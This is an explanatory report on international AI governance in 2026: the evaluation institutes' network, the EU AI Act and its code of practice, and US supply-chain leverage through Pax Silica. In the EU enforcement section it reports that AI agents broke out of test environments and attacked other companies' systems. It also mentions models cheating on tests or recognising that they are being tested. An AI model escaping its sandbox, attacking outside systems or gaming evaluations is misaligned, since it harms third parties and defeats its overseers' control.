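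Two months later, NIST, the US standards agency, gave the American account in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It says that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. NIST credits CAISI with founding the network and does not mention Britain's new role.

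These two accounts are compatible, since shared methods can increase public trust in Britain and also serve American policy, for instance by making CAISI's findings about Chinese models more credible abroad. The difference matters more when members choose what to measure next.

The order of events suggests that dropping "safety" from the network's name helped keep the United States in. The US institute had already lost the word in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. American officials were unlikely to have been comfortable promoting a network whose name still included it. They had also been absent from two joint tests, but were hosts again under the new name. In May 2026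 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its industry consortium too, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

None of the official statements mentions an American demand for the new name, and other members had little reason to defend the old one. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's title, and the EU's AI Office had never used either word in its name. The new name probably made American participation easier, but there is no direct evidence that other members agreed to it in exchange for that participation.

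The network's work has changed, which matters more than its new name. In 2025 it ran joint tests of whether safeguards held and whether agents would commit fraud. The guidance that followed in 2026 is mainly about measuring what models can do.

Coordinating the network has not protected Britain from American decisions either. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Narayan announced a reversal the following month. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was confident AISI would be able to test the latest models but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on any such outcome lasting.

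### From agreed principles to instructions

The members published their first points of agreement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, choose settings that suit that purpose, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them. They should check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty, and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. They should also consider other languages and cultures; the joint tests had already shown the need for this.

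Few competent testers would object to any of this. The members did not say which models to test or what score should cause concern, and they left five questions open. By July, three members had published papers on some of those questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers.

| Question left open in February 2026 | Answer proposed by July 2026 |
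|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are short? | France: identify the decision that the result will inform, then begin with light tests |
| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: as much as possible, but not hazardous datasets or details of successful jailbreaks |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
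| How should evaluators test a whole AI system, not just the model? | Singapore: build realistic environments and judge how the system reached a result as well as the result |

The first question is closest to what "safety" used to mean in the network's name. A test built on such a theory measures a step towards a particular harm, while a general benchmark may not be connected to any harm. The members have not agreed that tests need this connection.

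The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and released its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is meant for third-party evaluators, who don't work for the developer and often don't work for a government either. It covers automatically scored tests that use existing benchmarks.

An evaluator who wanted to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions would first define that ability and state what the definition leaves out, then look for a suitable benchmark. A benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models if they all already score close to the maximum, and a model's score will be too high if the questions were in its training data.

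The evaluator then tries out prompts and settings. The guide warns that one of the most common mistakes is refining the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. It recommends keeping two to five questions for first experiments, about 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. These shares are a rule of thumb, and on small benchmarks they make the final score imprecise. With 200 questions, about 50 would remain for the final test, and a model that answered 80% of those correctly would have a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 91%.

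During the test, the evaluator should run small batches first, repeat each question several times and keep complete logs. The logs should record the model version, the company hosting the model, the output settings and whether safeguards were on. If an AI model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its judgements. The evaluator should also read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested, and should investigate any result far from the developer's published score. Such a comparison might have revealed the problem with Singapore's 89.9% score in 2024 before the three institutes had to debug it together.

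The guide does not cover how to interpret results, test safeguards, test agents, study how much a model helps a person do harm, or measure how a model tends to behave. The institutes say they chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run those first, and they plan to work on agents next.

There is little sign yet that outsiders use the guide, which is still new. The guide draws on other people's standards. It refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and builds heavily on NIST's draft guidance. If a regulator, developer or testing firm cited the guide as the reason for its own procedure, that would be evidence of the guide's influence. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, calls the network one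 of the most tangible innovations of the summit series and wants to link it to the UN's scientific panel, but this praise doesn't show that anyone uses the guide. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reported that the British and Japanese leaders offered their institutes' expertise at Macron's meeting in November.

### Singapore between larger powers

Singapore has contributed more to the joint tests than its size would suggest. It produced one of the three sets of results in 2024, led the language test and led half of the test on agents. It also wrote the instructions for the human annotators and supplied Moonshot, the open-source testing software. Other governments joined the tests voluntarily, which shows that Singapore has convening power. It gained that power by doing work that everybody needed but few wanted to organise.

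Brokerage is a stricter test for Singapore to meet, because the network's members can all talk to one another directly. Singapore might instead act as a broker between the American and Chinese research communities.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities was published in May 2025 after a conference that brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere. The Consensus divides technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. It also argues that rivals can share some of this work without giving up an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers cooperate on aviation safety. It is an agreement among researchers about what to study, and does not commit governments to fund the work or developers to apply it.

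Singapore has official channels to both Washington and Beijing. It worked with NIST to map its AI testing framework onto the American one, and it holds a regular dialogue with China on digital policy. In September 2026 it was the only Asian country to join the Finnish and Norwegian call for international oversight of frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States and China did not join. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the risks cross borders and that effective safeguards need international cooperation.

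Singapore needs good relations with both the United States and China to broker between them, but nothing in the public record shows that it has carried a specific proposal or test result from one government to the other. Its opportunity to do so may also be shrinking, because senior American and Chinese officials met in September 2026 and promised further talks on AI safety. Singapore would still be useful for contacts among scientists, which can continue when official talks break down.

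### Who belongs in the network

Before the network first met, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed three groups in which institutes could help write standards. It rated each group on how quickly it could act, how widely others would accept its decisions and how much expertise it had.

| Model | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
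| Signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, test methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Terminology, technical compatibility |

The three groups could work in parallel, and institutes could take part in each. The first could draft a standard quickly and pass it to the third for wider approval.

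The network that emerged is close to the first model, and so far it has the predicted strengths and weaknesses. It ran three tests in its first year or so and published a guide within two years, much faster than a formal standards body usually works. But it has not agreed on safety thresholds, which the proposal considered the best use of a like-minded group. The members may be less like-minded than the proposal assumed, since setting a threshold means deciding when a risk is too high, and the American government of 2026 does not want an international body to decide that.

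One argument for including China is that its developers work close to the frontier, so a test method that they ignore covers only part of the risk. China also has organisations that do similar work to the institutes. Adan and colleagues mention the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, which evaluates models for the government, and the Shanghai AI Lab, whose testing platform is already widely used. A common approach to incidents might also build some trust between the two leading AI powers, even if they agreed on nothing else.

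Opponents of admitting China to the network worry about what it could learn. Testers discuss how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model and where safeguards fail, which could also help an attacker. American officials also suspect Beijing of trying to manipulate international organisations. China itself might not want to join a group made up mostly of American partners, where it would often be outnumbered.

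Adan and colleagues suggested a compromise with several tiers of membership. China could join as a non-voting associate, or individual Chinese scientists and laboratories could observe particular projects with fixed end dates. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project. Britain had similarly included China in only part of the Bletchley summit.

Admitting a Chinese government body to any tier of the network would be difficult now. The US institute has said that it takes part to counter authoritarian influence, so it would probably object. If the other members insisted, they could lose the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Excluding China harms the network's joint tests more than its published work. A tester in Shanghai can download the July guide and Singapore's software like anyone else, but the useful discoveries in the joint tests came from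 comparing unpublished code and transcripts, and Chinese testers take no part in those tests.

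## The European Union and access to its market

The European Union, a member of the institutes' network, has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model or act on a test result, which the network itself lacks. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks) in Europe, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore have to deal with its rules if they want European customers, even though neither ever joined a coalition with the EU.

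### How a market exports its rules

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) named this kind of influence, which takes two forms. In the *de facto* Brussels effect, companies adjust to EU rules in order to sell in Europe, then follow the same rules elsewhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. In the *de jure* effect, foreign governments adopt similar laws. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) explains that local companies that already comply may lobby for such laws, and that EU texts are easy to borrow because they are detailed and available in many languages.

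The Brussels effect is a form of material weight because it can produce a common standard without a meeting or a coalition. Critics see the lack of a coalition as a problem. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that people outside Europe end up under rules that they had no say in and that may not suit local conditions.

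Bradford sets five conditions that must all hold, and frontier models meet some better than others. One is that the market must be too large for global companies to give up. The leading American developers still sell in Europe, but not all of their products. By October 2026 Apple, Meta and OpenAI had each launched a new AI assistant in the United States that they largely withheld from the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026).

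The regulator also needs expertise. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts and has a contract with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, admitted in November 2026 that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press.

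A third condition is the political will to set strict rules. The AI Act places special duties on developers of models that carry systemic risk. They must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from cyberattack and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. California has its own law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, which makes it hard to tell how much of a Californian company's caution is due to EU rules.

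The fourth condition is that the target of regulation cannot move away. Bradford contrasts capital, which can move, with consumers, who mostly can't. A developer doesn't escape EU rules by training a model outside Europe if it then sells the model to Europeans. Market access gives the EU less power over models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Virkkunen maintains that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, but the threat of losing European sales is probably weaker before a model is ready to sell.

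### Can a company make a European version?

Bradford's last condition, *non-divisibility*, is the most disputed for AI. Companies follow one rule worldwide only if splitting their product would be impossible, too expensive or bad for their reputation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is divisible in a way that data protection was not. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to meet European privacy law, and had no reason to keep a weaker parallel system. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so tailoring them to each market would cost too much.

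Which argument is right depends on what a rule requires. Suppose a regulator worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it requires a report on the danger, the developer can send the report only to Brussels. If it requires a filter that blocks certain answers, the developer can apply the filter only to European users. But if it requires the developer to retrain the model to remove the ability, the developer would have to maintain two models to limit the change to Europe. Protection against theft is also hard to limit to Europe, since a thief who copies the model from a server in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception for this reason, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

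A company can most easily treat Europe as a separate market by releasing a model in America first and in Europe months later, which loses some revenue but requires no changes to the product. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) cites privacy law as a cause of such delays, and Marketplace also mentions interoperability rules, so the AI Act is only part of the explanation. Delay weakens the EU's influence on safety in particular, because if a developer does its safety work for Europe only shortly before launching there, users elsewhere will have had the model for months without it.

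### Writing the Code of Practice

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They chaired or vice-chaired four working groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald led risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led governance. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, jointly led the group on transparency and copyright. Nearly a thousand participants could comment on the drafts. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists developers, companies that build products on others' models, academics and civil society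 groups among them. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

Only the safety and security chapter is specific to the most advanced models. A company that signs it takes on a sequence of tasks:

1. Write a framework for managing severe risks, much like the safety policies that several developers already had.
2. Identify the risks of each model, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.
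3. Measure those risks and compare them with limits that the company has set in advance.
4. Add safeguards, and do not go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable.
5. Report the results to the AI Office, and keep watching the model after release.

The chapter also sets deadlines for incident reports, which the Act requires only "without undue delay". The deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some other harms. The third step is the weakest because the company chooses its own limits. Virkkunen calls outside testing an obligation for very capable models, while Schwab and colleagues find that the EU's technical rules stop short of requiring it. The code asks for independent evaluators but allows exceptions, which probably explains the difference.

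Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the code. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the AI Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. The safety chapter therefore covers most of the leading American developers but none of the main Chinese ones.

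Signing the code has limited legal effect, because every developer must obey the Act whether or not it signs. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while others must show it another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity, which could have extended them beyond the signatories.

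Drafting the code counts as convening because companies could decline to take part or to sign. Unlike Britain's invitations to Bletchley, the process was backed by a law. Developers knew that the Act would bind them whatever the code contained, so taking part gave them a chance to shape how they would have to comply. The American government accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign. Meta's refusal to sign is evidence against that, although a small developer with fewer lawyers might have felt less free to refuse. The Commission has since kept the signatories together in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, where it regularly meets with rival companies to discuss how to apply the code.

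### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

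So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq, though press reports often connect that figure with safety. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

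On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because developers did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

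If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine. No fine or market restriction under these rules had been reported by early December. Three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of powers. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, since the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

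The EU's legal powers may already have improved its access to models. By early August Anthropic had agreed to let the EU examine Mythos after months of requests, according to 고's *EU, AI 규제 칼 빼들었다* (2026), a report for the Korean news agency Newspim. Britain's AISI, which has no power to demand access but gained it through expertise and good relations, had published its own evaluation in April. The EU gained access just as its powers took effect, which suggests that they helped, though the American restrictions on foreign access in June could also explain some of the delay.

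### Standards that arrived late

A company that follows a *harmonised standard* can obtain a legal presumption of compliance, which the Code of Practice does not provide. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two recognised European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to turn the law's requirements into technical specifications. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, created in June 2021, drafts each standard. National members then comment and vote on the draft in an "enquiry", and a second, formal vote normally follows. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Regulators can still challenge that presumption, but the company no longer has to prove compliance from scratch.

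This process took much longer than the law allowed. In April 2025, Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably run into 2026. The hundreds of experts involved disagreed about working methods and who should be allowed to participate. Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, thought these disputes reflected a real conflict between meeting the deadline and reaching broad agreement on sound standards. The European Ombudsman also received a complaint about the transparency of the drafting.

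In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded with an exceptional measure, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry on a delayed standard went well, they would skip the formal vote and leave the remaining comments for the next version. A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Weaker consensus could make experts harder to convene, because they give their time to a standards committee partly in return for a say in the final text.

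The first standard, EN 18286, covers how a company manages the quality of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. No harmonised standard yet exists for general-purpose models, so the voluntary code remains the most detailed European text on frontier safety.

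The EU's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one of the reasons. The EU kept the duties for frontier models in place and added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

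Postponing the rules weakens the influence the EU gets from its market in two ways. Companies that expect another delay have reason to put off redesigning their products, and foreign lawmakers considering a European model cannot see how it works in practice. For high-risk systems, they will not have a full year of experience to study until at least 2028. The rules for frontier developers have not been postponed, so the effect on them is probably smaller, though they too may wonder whether the EU will keep to its dates.

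### Who has copied the EU

Schwab and colleagues give the best evidence so far on the *de jure* effect. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each provision separately, noting who had to comply and whether it was binding, and also noted where they had confirmed that no rule existed. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

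The search produced 101 relevant instruments. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, France and Germany, so only seventeen could have copied EU law from outside.

| Feature of the EU's rules | Found in the seventeen others |
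|---|---|
| A capability threshold decides which models the law covers | South Korea |
| Binding, economy-wide duty on developers to assess risk | South Korea |
| Binding duty on developers to evaluate models | South Korea, or none |
| Binding duty on developers to report serious incidents | None |
| Evaluation body with power to act on its findings | None |
| Binding duties for developers proposed in a bill | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria |

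The entry for evaluation is uncertain because the paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes an evaluation duty, while its detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Even if Article 30 counts as such a duty, South Korea has not simply copied the European rules, since its Act does not list loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks to assess.

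Draft bills show more European influence than laws do. A Chilean expert described the government's bill as closely modelled on the AI Act. Academics, companies and civil society groups opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The other three bills have not passed either.

Other countries have more often taken up the idea of regulating high-risk uses than general-purpose models. This is awkward for the EU because the high-risk rules are the ones it has postponed. However, the study measures similarity, and a government can arrive at a similar rule without copying the EU's. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which favours the EU in any comparison. They chose the sample deliberately rather than at random, so its proportions do not apply to the rest of the world. They did not examine whether anyone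 obeys the rules, though a Japanese interviewee told them that companies in Japan treat ministry guidance as an order.

### Whether the moment is passing

AI policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks the time for European influence on frontier AI has passed. Earlier EU technology rules spread while few politicians elsewhere were paying attention. AI is now a strategic priority for the US government, which resists foreign control over American developers, and Leicht considers European enforcement against them politically fragile. He advises countries without frontier developers to focus on how people use AI within their borders. President Trump's response to a separate competition case partly supports his view. When the EU fined Google about $1 billion, Trump threatened substantial tariffs, and a large fine on OpenAI could provoke a similar response.

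The EU's rules appear to have become more relevant to developers since they were written. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators and coordination between companies. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that much of this had been European law since August 2025. Most leading American developers have also signed the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's first questions. A developer that wants its rivals to accept the same burdens may find a European requirement useful.

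Leicht's case is stronger on governments than on companies. South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study with anything close to the EU's binding rules for frontier models, and tariff threats may discourage others from following. But companies have kept selling in Europe and accepted detailed obligations there. It is still unknown whether those obligations change how they build models. The Commission's first attempt to restrict a popular American model will be a much harder test than a questionnaire.

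Bradford's theory predicts that the EU will turn to negotiation where its market power is not enough, and it has begun to do so. The Commission signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for global rules in September 2026. After Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the November elections, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, and Virkkunen said it was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In those forums, the EU cannot make market access conditional on agreement as easily as it can with a company, and the United States is a member of all three.

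## The United States and the AI supply chain

The United States gets its material leverage mainly from its suppliers. Most of the companies that design advanced chips and build the best AI models are subject to American law. A government that dislikes American policy still needs those chips and may want those models. The EU's leverage comes instead from its customers, and a developer that dislikes European rules can launch elsewhere first.

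### What Washington can offer or withhold

According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), private AI investment in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on computing power for AI. The EU plans to build up to seven very large AI computing centres with about €30 billion in public and private money, roughly a twentieth of what those five companies may spend that year.

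Most of this money belongs to companies and private investors, so the government cannot simply promise it to an ally. It has more say over who may use American computing power. Officials can encourage companies to build data centres in friendly countries, or restrict what foreign customers do with the chips they rent. Brookings says that if middle powers tried to build their own capacity, Washington could threaten measures such as tighter conditions in cloud contracts.

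Chip design gives Washington its most precise leverage, because the government can require export licences for advanced chips and then grant, refuse or withdraw them. In 2025 it began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and later reversed the decision. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology. Even projects meant to reduce dependence can remain subject to American controls. For example, Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, plans to run its models for robots and industry on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

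The American lead in models is narrower. South Korea's science ministry, citing a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counted 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese ones and eight Korean ones. The count does not measure how capable each model is. Washington can let allies test models early, as Britain's institute has done, or withhold the models altogether. Withholding them is clumsy, as its June 2026 order on Anthropic showed. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls. Anyone can also download near-frontier Chinese models at very low cost, so a government that loses an American model has an alternative, but it would find the chips much harder to replace.

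### Control of central points

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a position like this becomes political power. Networks of trade, finance and communication tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an opponent off, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*.

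Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. To use a hub this way, a state needs jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions capable of exploiting it. The targets then have a strong reason to look for a way around the hub.

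A hub in the chip supply chain has a more secure position than an information broker, because two countries that need chips can't get them from each other.

Chips fit the theory well in some respects. Washington has jurisdiction over the leading designers, and its export-control offices have used the chokepoint against China since October 2022. The panopticon effect is newer. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates proposed a platform for tracking where advanced American-origin chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact* reports that the platform, based on technology from the Emirati company G42, would use cryptography to monitor use continuously instead of relying on periodic audits. A government that wants American chips may therefore offer to let others monitor how it uses them. Such a platform might one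 day help verify an international limit on large training runs, though the Emirati proposal covers whether the chips' use is authorised, not whether what people train on them is safe.

The theory fits less well because the United States is not the only hub. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points to a bottleneck in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, which relies on machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Japan and South Korea supply materials, memory chips and production equipment that American companies need. Washington had to coordinate its 2022 export controls with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Brookings advises these countries not to use their positions to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation.

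The threat of exclusion can also alienate countries that the United States wants as partners. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. India, Singapore and the UAE were in the second tier and objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration withdrew the system, and all three countries later joined its supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, which offered them access as partners.

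### Pax Silica from Washington to San Francisco

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. They wanted to work together on every stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models. The declaration's most attractive line for a prospective member commits signatories only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology (*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

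The State Department appears to have chosen members for what they could contribute. As the Atlantic Council describes it, Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, Israel and Britain have specialised chip designers, and India has engineers. Qatar and the UAE have energy and large state investment funds. Singapore is a communications hub and the regional base of many American companies. The Netherlands would have been an obvious member because of ASML, but at the time it preferred to take part without signing, despite repeated American approaches.

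Ten countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, in the week of a second summit. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), after France had at first opposed it. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 governments had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity (text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*).

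| Text | Signatories | Main promises | Safety of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains and investment security; try to give trusted partners access to technology | Calls trustworthy systems essential to security; no tests or safeguards |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Favour regulation that promotes innovation; explore joint exports; widen access to computing power | Wants companies to be able to test and deploy secure, trusted AI; no tests or safeguards |
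| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure; set up working groups | Mentions misuse of sensitive technologies once; no tests or safeguards |

The ten governments that signed the declaration in San Francisco were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. The State Department called the event a "Founders Retreat", so the other members may not have been invited, and their absence is weak evidence that they refused. The signatories defined two things to protect. *Sensitive technologies* are those whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. *Critical infrastructure* includes the ports, power supplies and communications networks on which AI supply chains depend. The five proposed working groups cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important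 sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration contains no deadlines and no way to check compliance.

Most of the benefits to members are still prospective. The Atlantic Council mentions "concierge" services for governments that want to buy American AI products, but adds that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia in Washington's AI export programme. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund. In August it invited bids of up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, it could not confirm any payments from the fund or a winning bidder. Even if Congress approves the whole fund, it will equal less than 0.05% of what the five big technology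 companies may invest in 2026.

Almost all of Pax Silica concerns security of supply, and the word "safety" does not appear in any of the three texts. Safety and supply security overlap on theft, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. The working group on security and resilience could take up model testing if its members wanted to. The Atlantic Council argues that even a coalition devoted to innovation needs standards, because a product made for one member's market may not meet another's rules. It would like Pax Silica to become a common regulatory zone. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the June statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which suggests that the zone's rules would not be strict.

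At the launch, the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and was not trying to isolate any country, according to VOA (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) instead describes an "exclusive small circle". A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August gives this complaint some support. According to Brookings, the draft says that the 35 governments that signed the June statement cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but the likely target was China's new cooperation organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not find out whether the department would send it.

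### Why Washington stays out of other texts

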